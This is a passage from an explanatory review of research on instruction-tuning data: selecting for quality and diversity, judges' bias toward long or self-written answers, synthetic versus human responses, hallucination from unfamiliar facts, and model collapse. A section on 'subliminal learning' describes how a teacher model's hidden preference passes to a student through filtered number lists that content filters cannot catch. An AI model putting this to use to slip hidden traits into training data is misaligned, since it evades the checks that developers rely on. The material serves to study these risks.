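Here $A$ is the set chosen so far, $q(a)$ is the quality of example $a$, and $d(a \mid A)$ is how much adding $a$ would raise facility location, a measure of how well the set covers the pool. Selection depends only on quality when $\alpha = 1$ and only on diversity when $\alpha = 0$.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the set already has many requests for poems. Another such request has a quality of 0.9 but adds only 0.1 to coverage, so it scores 0.5. A question about tax law has a quality of 0.6 and adds 0.6 to coverage, so it scores 0.6 and is selected.

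Selecting Alpaca examples for quality alone produced a less diverse set than random selection. Giving diversity a moderate weight as well made the set more diverse, with little loss of quality.

Bukharin and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on small selections from five datasets. A reward model, trained on human preferences to score answers, then marked the results. The table gives the average score for each model's worst tenth of answers and its best tenth:

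| Source | Worst: random | Worst: quality | Worst: QDIT | Best: random | Best: quality | Best: QDIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 2.62 | 3.41 | 3.50 | 9.53 | 10.45 | 10.45 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 2.58 | 3.39 | 3.55 | 9.59 | 10.39 | 10.34 |
| Mixture of three datasets | 2.26 | 2.97 | 3.05 | 8.80 | 9.67 | 9.68 |
| Alpaca | 2.11 | 2.31 | 2.51 | 8.99 | 9.07 | 8.79 |
| Dolly | 1.47 | 2.08 | 2.23 | 6.14 | 7.75 | 7.87 |

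Quality accounts for most of the improvement over random selection. Adding diversity raised the worst scores by about another 5% and left the best ones about the same. This makes sense if a broader set prepares the model for more kinds of request.

The reward model appears to be the same one that rated the quality of most of the training data. This would inflate the scores of both quality selection and QDIT, but it gives QDIT no obvious advantage. QDIT also beat quality selection on the hardest prompts for four of the five datasets when Claude 2 was the separate judge.

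Results on some benchmarks with fixed answers are similar. On DROP, a test of reasoning about passages, LLaMA scored 17.0 after training on 10,000 UltraChat examples chosen for quality, 26.2 with examples chosen at random, and 26.7 with examples chosen by QDIT. But on MMLU, quality selection and QDIT scored within a point of each other, and both beat random selection.

Selecting data for diversity without regard to quality seems to help much less. In NovelSelect's tests, QDIT's diversity measure on its own did only slightly better than random selection.

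### Varying instructions and responses separately

In *From Macro to Micro*, Li and colleagues measured variety by counting tokens, tags and groups of similar embeddings. Their 117,000 instructions came from Alpaca, ShareGPT, Dolly and LIMA (a small hand-picked dataset), and a version of Llama 3.1 70B generated all the responses.

The table shows how many points Llama 2 7B gained between the least and most varied sets, estimated from straight lines fitted to the results. A model trained on a random 10,000 examples would score 50.

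| What varied | Measure | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | groups | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Instructions | tags | 4.9 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Instructions | tokens | −5.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Responses | groups | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Responses | tags | 3.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Responses | tokens | 5.4 | 6.7 | 10.1 |

A wider range of topics and tasks in the instructions improved performance, but the benefit shrank as the datasets grew. With 30,000 examples, even the least varied set may have covered most of what was on the test. More varied tokens in the instructions made performance worse. Li and colleagues suspect that models need to see the same wording repeatedly to learn what it means. Alternatively, the selection method, which favours examples with many unused tokens, may have picked long instructions full of names and pasted text.

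Varied tokens in the responses had the largest effect. Li and colleagues attribute this to the loss covering only the responses. The same pattern appeared with Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B. With Llama 3 8B, it also appeared on MMLU and LiveBench, which don't rely on a model's judgement.

When Li and colleagues counted whole words instead of tokens, the clear relationship disappeared. If the benefit came from a rich vocabulary, counting words should have worked about as well. They argue that tokens match how the model processes text, but the result suggests that their method may be selecting for something other than variety.

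The study doesn't fully control for the origin of the instructions. People wrote some of them and a model wrote others, so a more diverse selection could have a different share of each. The main judge was also the model that wrote the responses, so it may have favoured the student models that imitated it most closely, but GPT-4o and a Qwen model gave similar rankings on some of the datasets.

### Long responses and the judges that like them

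Response length predicted performance better than any diversity metric in that study. In *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Shen (2024) selected examples solely by length, taking those with the longest responses. Shen also made a diverse selection by drawing equally from 100 K-means clusters of instructions, and a high-quality selection using ChatGPT's ratings of the examples.

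Shen fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on each selection and had GPT-4 compare the answers. The winning score is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so anything above 1 favours the longest responses:

| Dataset | Examples chosen | Longest against diverse | Longest against high-quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Alpaca | 9,000 | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| WizardLM | 4,200 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
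| Dolly | 1,000 | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| Dolly | 3,000 | 1.29 | 1.14 |

Models fine-tuned on the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples won every comparison, including the one with models fine-tuned on the full dataset of 52,002, where they scored 1.45. They won even though the longest examples were a narrow set, in which "write", "generate", "create" and "compose" were the main verbs in 70% of the instructions. Models fine-tuned on the 1,000 shortest examples lost to those fine-tuned on the full dataset almost every time.

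GPT-4 may simply favor long answers. Shen examined 50 comparisons that the long-response model had won against the model trained on all of Alpaca. In 33 of them, both answers met the request about equally well and GPT-4 chose the more detailed one. Shen agreed that the detail made those answers more helpful, and found only four cases where GPT-4 had chosen a worse answer for its detail. Still, detail alone decided two-thirds of the sample, and Shen had proposed the method being judged.

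Shen also told GPT-4 to ignore length, and its verdicts matched the earlier ones 94% of the time. This may mean that length had little influence, or that GPT-4 can't ignore it when told to.

Other evidence suggests that judges do reward length. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, the average number of different tokens in a model's answers correlated at 0.96 with its AlpacaEval score, and longer answers nearly always contain more different tokens. GPT-4 also gave the 7-billion-parameter Tülu a higher score than a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human data (48.6% against 43.4%), but human raters found the larger model's answers acceptable more often.

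But judges' taste can't explain all of Shen's results. On seven benchmarks with fixed answers, the model trained on Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses averaged 49.9, compared with 48.1 for high-quality examples, 47.9 for random ones and 47.8 for diverse ones. About two-thirds of the lead over the diverse selection came from one benchmark, BBH, where training on diverse examples lowered the base model's score from 39.6 to 31.9 and training on long ones raised it to 41.3. Long responses may contain more reasoning, and they provide far more training text for the same number of examples. A diverse selection with the same total length would have been a fairer comparison, but Shen didn't test one.

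### When to choose breadth and when to choose consistency

Breadth helps most when people will ask for things that the training data doesn't cover. The rewriting models needed broad data to apply new rules, and QDIT improved the worst answers more than the best. A general chatbot gets many requests its training data doesn't cover, which may be why instructions from real users worked well for training one. Consistency suits a narrow job where the form of a good answer is known in advance, such as answering questions from a manual.

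A dataset can also combine diversity and consistency by having a single good teacher answer a wide range of instructions, as in Ma and colleagues' datasets. Most of the evidence that consistency helps concerns the responses, or how familiar the data is to the student. There is much less evidence that repetitive instructions are themselves useful.

Programming falls somewhere in between, since every request is for code but the problems vary widely. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two code models on 20,000 model-written coding examples, then replaced some of these with examples from Alpaca. The scores are average pass rates on four versions of two coding tests:

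| Alpaca examples (of 20,000) | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | CodeQwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| 1,000 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| 2,000 | 67.2 | 68.1 |
| 3,000 | 66.2 | 67.9 |
| 4,000 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 5,000 | 64.5 | 66.9 |

With 4,000 Alpaca examples, the published results for the two models are identical on every test, which looks like a copying error. The other results show a fairly clear pattern in which a small share of general instructions improved the models' code, but a larger share left less room for coding examples.

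The gains are small, though, and for DeepSeek-Coder they come almost entirely from one test. With 2,000 Alpaca examples, its HumanEval score rose from 62.2 to 68.3, or ten more problems solved out of 164. Its score on the other test, MBPP, fell from 75.7 to 75.4.

When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 75,000 examples, the best mixture had 2,500 that weren't about code, half from Alpaca and half from a collection of reasoning problems. The model trained on it scored 68.4, compared with 66.4 for code alone. With 15,000 such examples, the score fell to 65.9.

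## Effects on the variety, factuality and biases of outputs

Benchmark scores reveal little about how varied a model's answers are, how much it makes up, or whose writing it favours. All three depend heavily on the responses in the training data. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) kept the same set of human-written instructions and varied the source of the responses.

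### Dolly with new answers

Schaffelder and Gatt set aside about 1,500 of Dolly's examples for testing and built several versions of the rest. One version keeps the answers by Databricks staff. In the one-teacher versions, a Llama 3.1 model answers every instruction. In the several-teacher versions, four models from different developers, including the same Llama, each answer a quarter of the instructions. Some versions use small teachers (about 8 to 10 billion parameters), some use medium ones (70 to 123 billion), and some use large ones such as GPT-4o.

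The students were Meta's instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Each was trained for three epochs with LoRA. The 8B student learned only from small teachers, so its single teacher was a copy of itself.

| Measure | Human answers | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 78.5 | 243.2 |
| Lexical diversity | 89.15 | 79.60 |
| Semantic diversity | 0.971 | 0.951 |

Lexical diversity is 100 × (1 − Self-BLEU), and semantic diversity is the mean cosine distance between sentences. The gap in lexical diversity is less certain than it looks. Schaffelder and Gatt describe the 89.15 as a comparison between responses, but their appendix lists the same number as a score for repetition within single responses. The 79.60 also can't be the average of all twelve teachers, which is 81.5, because it is lower than the average for every size of teacher (80.3 to 82.3).

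If the score does measure repetition within a response, the models' longer answers put them at a disadvantage. Length isn't the whole explanation, though, because Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote answers of about the same length but scored 75.8 and 83.0, respectively. The semantic gap is small, probably because the instructions already determine most of what an answer is about.

The clearest difference is in how fast new words appear. Schaffelder and Gatt fitted Heaps' law, which estimates the number of different words $V$ in a text of $n$ tokens:

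$$V(n) = K n^{\beta}$$

$K$ is 12.5 and $\beta$ is 0.618 for the human answers, compared with 21.2 and 0.551 for Llama 3.1 8B. After 1,000 tokens, the formula gives slightly more words for Llama (about 960, against 890 for the human answers), but after a million tokens it gives about 43,000 for Llama and 64,000 for the human answers.

### What perplexity shows

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token:

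$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If a model gives "Lima" a probability of 0.5 and the end marker 0.9, the perplexity of that answer is about 1.5.

Schaffelder and Gatt used perplexity in two ways. They measured how predictable each student's answers were to the original Llama, which shows how far training had moved the student's writing. They also measured how well each student could predict the human answers in the test set. These averages leave out extreme values, and the 70B column is for medium-sized teachers:

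| Who wrote the training answers | Original 8B, on the student's answers | 8B student, on human answers | 70B student, on human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody (untuned) | 1.30 | 8.33 | 5.94 |
| one teacher | 1.26 | 11.04 | 5.86 |
| several teachers | 1.38 | 6.88 | 4.42 |
| people | 2.68 | 4.34 | 3.68 |

Training the 8B model on its own answers made its writing slightly more predictable and made it worse at predicting human text. Training on answers from several teacher models improved its predictions of human text, and training on human answers improved them most. The last result is the least surprising, because the same employees wrote the training and test answers.

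Training on a single teacher's answers did not always make a model worse at predicting human text. The 70B model's perplexity on human text stayed about the same after training on its own answers or on those of Llama 3.1 405B. It rose significantly, from 5.94 to 6.88, only when the 8B model was the sole teacher.

Evidence is mixed on whether using several teachers keeps a student's output varied. Within single answers, the 8B student's lexical diversity was 75.1 before training, 73.1 after training with one teacher and 75.5 with several. Across 100 different answers, it was higher for one teacher (53.7) than for several (53.0) or for people (52.1). The 70B student's lexical diversity was higher with several teachers on both measures. Semantic diversity did not change significantly for either student.

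### A judge that favours its own writing

Models that grade answers tend to favour text they wrote themselves. To measure this, Schaffelder and Gatt collected summaries of 100 news articles from people and from the models in each size group. They showed a judge two summaries, A and B, and turned its probabilities for the two letters into a preference:

$$S_A = \frac{p(A)}{p(A)+p(B)}$$

The self-preference score is the judge's average preference for the original Llama's summaries minus its average preference for the other summaries. If those averages are 0.70 and 0.45, the score is 0.25.

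| Who wrote the training answers | 8B judge | 70B judge (medium teachers) |
|---|---|---|
| nobody (untuned) | 0.258 | 0.238 |
| one teacher | 0.193 | 0.179 |
| several teachers | 0.159 | 0.126 |
| people | −0.013 | 0.060 |

All the training reduced self-preference, and training on human answers nearly eliminated it in the 8B judge. But that judge picked every source's summaries almost exactly half the time. An unbiased judge might do this if all the summaries were equally good, but so would one that guesses, or one that always picks the first summary, because each pair appears in both orders. Testing whether the judge can still recognise a bad summary would distinguish an unbiased judge from the other two.

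The 70B judge's preference for model-written over human summaries, a different kind of bias, remained strong after training on human answers, falling only from 0.620 to 0.498.

Both human and synthetic answers also tended to weaken the students' refusals of harmful requests.

Schaffelder and Gatt caution that using several teachers changes more than diversity, since the teachers also differ in style and in how their developers aligned them. The source of the text also changed for the 8B student, which trained only on its own output when it had one teacher but got three-quarters of its text from other models when it had several. A version with Qwen as the only teacher would have shown whether the benefit came from having several teachers or from having a teacher other than the student itself.

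### Style comes easily, knowledge doesn't

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested whether a small open model could match ChatGPT by training on its answers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of chatbot conversations, mostly from ShareGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

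The models had learned to sound like ChatGPT. The last column below compares ChatGPT with a second answer of its own, which gives a rough upper limit:

| Resemblance to ChatGPT | LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | ChatGPT, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Correlation in answer length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

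Their factual knowledge did not improve to match. On Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, LLaMA 7B's score fell from 17 to 10 after training on the broad mixture of conversations. It rose to 22 when the model was trained instead on 6,000 question-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test. ChatGPT itself scored 31. Format may explain part of the fall, because the test requires an exact match and conversations teach a model to answer in full sentences. Still, the broad mixture's great variety did not improve the score on this test.

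*Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) suggests why style transfers first. In one of its datasets, every answer about French cooking had a warm opening and the same kind of headings, but the facts varied, so training repeated the style in every example and each fact only rarely. The experiments used small models, and this explanation is an interpretation of those models' failures that nobody has tested separately.

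The 2023 conclusion needs updating, because a model's style can include how it works through a problem. Later teacher models write out long chains of reasoning, and a student model that copies these can become better at solving problems. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares word use on competition maths problems and finds that a student trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning uses logical connectors much as R1 does. It suggests that this style is more effective than the student's earlier one.

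Reasoning for longer may not help a student model produce a fact it lacks, such as an obscure date. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) reports that students can copy a teacher's overconfidence, which can lead them to invent an answer when they should admit uncertainty. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that training on a reasoning model's output, with no further training stage, introduces subtler false claims.

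Student models may also acquire a teacher's social biases. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found stereotypes in 10.5% of distilled reasoning models' outputs on harmless prompts, compared with 4.9% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. These are averages over groups of models that differ in other ways, so the teachers may not account for the whole gap.

### Traits that the text doesn't show

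A student model can pick up a teacher model's preference from unrelated text, an effect that Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers, fine-tune a student on the rest, and ask the student for its favourite animal. The student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

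Cloud and colleagues found that this mostly required teacher and student to share a base model. A simplified version of the theory shows why shared weights help. Suppose both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher's preference comes from a small change $\delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

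$$\delta \cdot \eta J^{\top}J\delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

So the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, even if the outputs are only numbers. A student with different weights has a different matrix $J'$, so $\delta \cdot \eta J'^{\top}J\delta$ could just as well be negative.

The effect also extends to skills and ordinary instruction data. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model trained to count letters with 97.6% accuracy answered 11,000 Alpaca instructions. A student with the same base model reached about 44% accuracy in letter counting after training on these answers, while a control student trained on answers from Qwen without the letter-counting training scored 26.6%. A student from the Nemotron family gained almost nothing, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for its control.

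Most other tests across model families show little or no effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained student models on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers.

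Shared weights therefore help a lot but are not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) confirmed this with small base models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than every control student, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. The contrast was smaller for OLMo models.

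Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the prompt and the size of the LoRA matrices, and that it disappeared with full fine-tuning. At the best setting, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt from training and in 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. But Tang and colleagues got transfer with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the only cause.

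A filter for words about cats would remove nothing from a list of numbers, and a diversity score wouldn't detect a preference for cats either. The risk is greatest when a model generates its own training data, as GPT-3 did for Self-Instruct. It should be much lower for Alpaca, which was made by fine-tuning LLaMA on data from a teacher with a different base model. However, ordinary prose may be less safe than numbers, since Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered natural-language text.

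### Facts the student doesn't know

Human-written answers also have a drawback, because they can include facts that the model being fine-tuned doesn't know. For example, a writer who knows about an obscure actor might give her year of birth. If the model doesn't know that year, training on the answer may teach it to give birth years even when it doesn't know them.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, first tested this idea on biographies. They had Llama 2 7B write training biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents. The documents raised the FActScore (the share of supported claims) of Llama's own biographies from 39.1 to 55.4. Yet a model trained on the biographies written with documents scored 35.7, while one trained on those written from memory scored 37.9. Llama wrote both training sets, so a difference in style is unlikely to explain the lower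 score.

The 2.2-point gap is small, but it became much larger in preference training. Training the model to prefer biographies written with retrieved facts over those written from memory lowered the score to 23.5. When both the preferred and rejected examples came from memory, the score was 41.6.

Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 OpenAssistant instructions. For FLAME, they had a model identify the instructions that call for facts. They kept the volunteers' answers to the others, and replaced those to the factual ones with answers that the base model had written after seeing five similar examples. This is how the students did on new biographies:

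| Training answers | Correct claims | False claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model with examples) | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1 |
| people's | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 |
| the base model's own | 19.6 | 20.6 | 48.5 |
| both (FLAME) | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5 |

The student trained on people's answers made slightly more correct claims than the others, but many more false ones. FLAME also followed instructions about as well, winning 51.2% of comparisons against it, but had no advantage on a third set of factual questions (54.2 against 54.4).

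Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, did not reproduce the gain when they trained Qwen 3 4B on 3,468 OpenAssistant examples. The model scored 33.4 on biographies with FLAME and 34.1 with the original human answers, and the two tied on a broader set of subjects. A base model also makes false claims when it writes from memory, and training on those claims may cancel out the benefit.

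Becker and colleagues' own method keeps the human answer but removes factual claims the base model doesn't know. A stronger model splits each answer into claims and writes five questions about each factual one. The base model answers every question twice. A claim stays if at least two of the questions get an answer that matches it and no more than two get one that contradicts it. About 79% of the factual claims passed, and the stronger model rewrote the answers to leave out the rest.

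The method raised the biography score from 34.1 to 76.4, but this score counts a refusal as a perfect answer. The student refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, compared with four for the student trained on the unedited answers. In the biographies it wrote, the share of supported claims rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, but the total number of supported claims fell by about half.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Becker and colleagues changed only the mix of claims. Every training set had the same instructions and the same number of refusals:

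| Known claims in training answers | Biographies refused (of 500) | Supported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Training on unfamiliar claims does seem to make a model invent facts, but the effect doesn't change steadily with the share of unfamiliar claims. Raising the share of known claims in the training data from none to half barely changed the share of claims in the model's output that were supported. Output improved only when all the unknown claims were removed, partly because the student model declined to write about the people it had the least information about.

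This argument also applies to answers written by models. A large teacher model has learned many facts that a small student hasn't, and the harm from the retrieved documents came through text that Llama had written. When Becker and colleagues trained Qwen on the much larger Tülu 3 mixture, it scored 33.3 on biographies, no better than with the volunteers' answers. The argument is strongest against detailed answers about obscure subjects, whether people or models write them.

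### Training on generated text again and again

A normal self-instruct dataset involves only one step from teacher to student. If each student then writes the training data for the next model, rare kinds of instruction can disappear. Suppose one instruction in 10,000 is about tax law, and each model writes 10,000 instructions for its successor. There is a 37% chance that a given round contains no tax law instructions. If the next model learns only from that round, it may never write one.

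Chance alone narrows a large dataset slowly, however. If each model reproduced the distribution of its training data perfectly and wrote $n$ new instructions, the probability that two random instructions are for different tasks would be multiplied on average by $1-1/n$ in each generation. With 10,000 instructions, it would still be 99.5% of its original value after 50 generations. Faster narrowing needs another cause that acts in every generation, such as a low sampling temperature or a teacher model's bias toward certain tasks.

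Human data limits the loss by putting the rare tasks back. Suppose 1% of human instructions are about tax law, and each model halves the share of such instructions in what it writes. Trained only on its predecessor's output, the fifth model would write about 0.03%. If a share $\alpha$ of every training set is human, the share in the training data settles at

$$\frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha} \times 1\%$$

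The rare task's share is 0.18% with one-tenth human data and 0.67% with half. Mixing in human data stops the decline, but the share remains below its original level.

Experiments generally show that the danger lies in replacing human data with generated text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that errors remain bounded when generated text accumulates alongside the original human data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that, without enough fresh human data, the damage typically appears within a few generations. However, *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

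These findings don't necessarily conflict, because "model collapse" has several meanings, and a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, counted eight meanings in 28 papers, including growing errors, vanishing variety and the loss of rare cases. They argue that the most alarming scenarios are unrealistic because developers don't delete their human data after each round, but they consider the loss of rare cases a real danger.

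They also reinterpret an experiment in which Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small model on its own output. Perplexity on human text rose at first, then fell and settled at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. This counts as model collapse under some definitions but not others.

How quickly outputs lose variety also depends on the model. *Break Step* (2026) repeated the cycle with eight small base models, fine-tuning a fresh copy of each on 2,100 filtered continuations per generation. The variety of four-word sequences fell fastest in models such as StableLM 2 and slowest in SmolLM2.

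Removing repetitive texts before each round helps somewhat. In *No Model Required* (2026), training with such a filter produced output with 42% more distinct three-word sequences than training without it. But a filter can't restore a task that has already disappeared from the data, so the proportion of human-written data still matters. That proportion may be smaller than labeled if some contributors used a chatbot.
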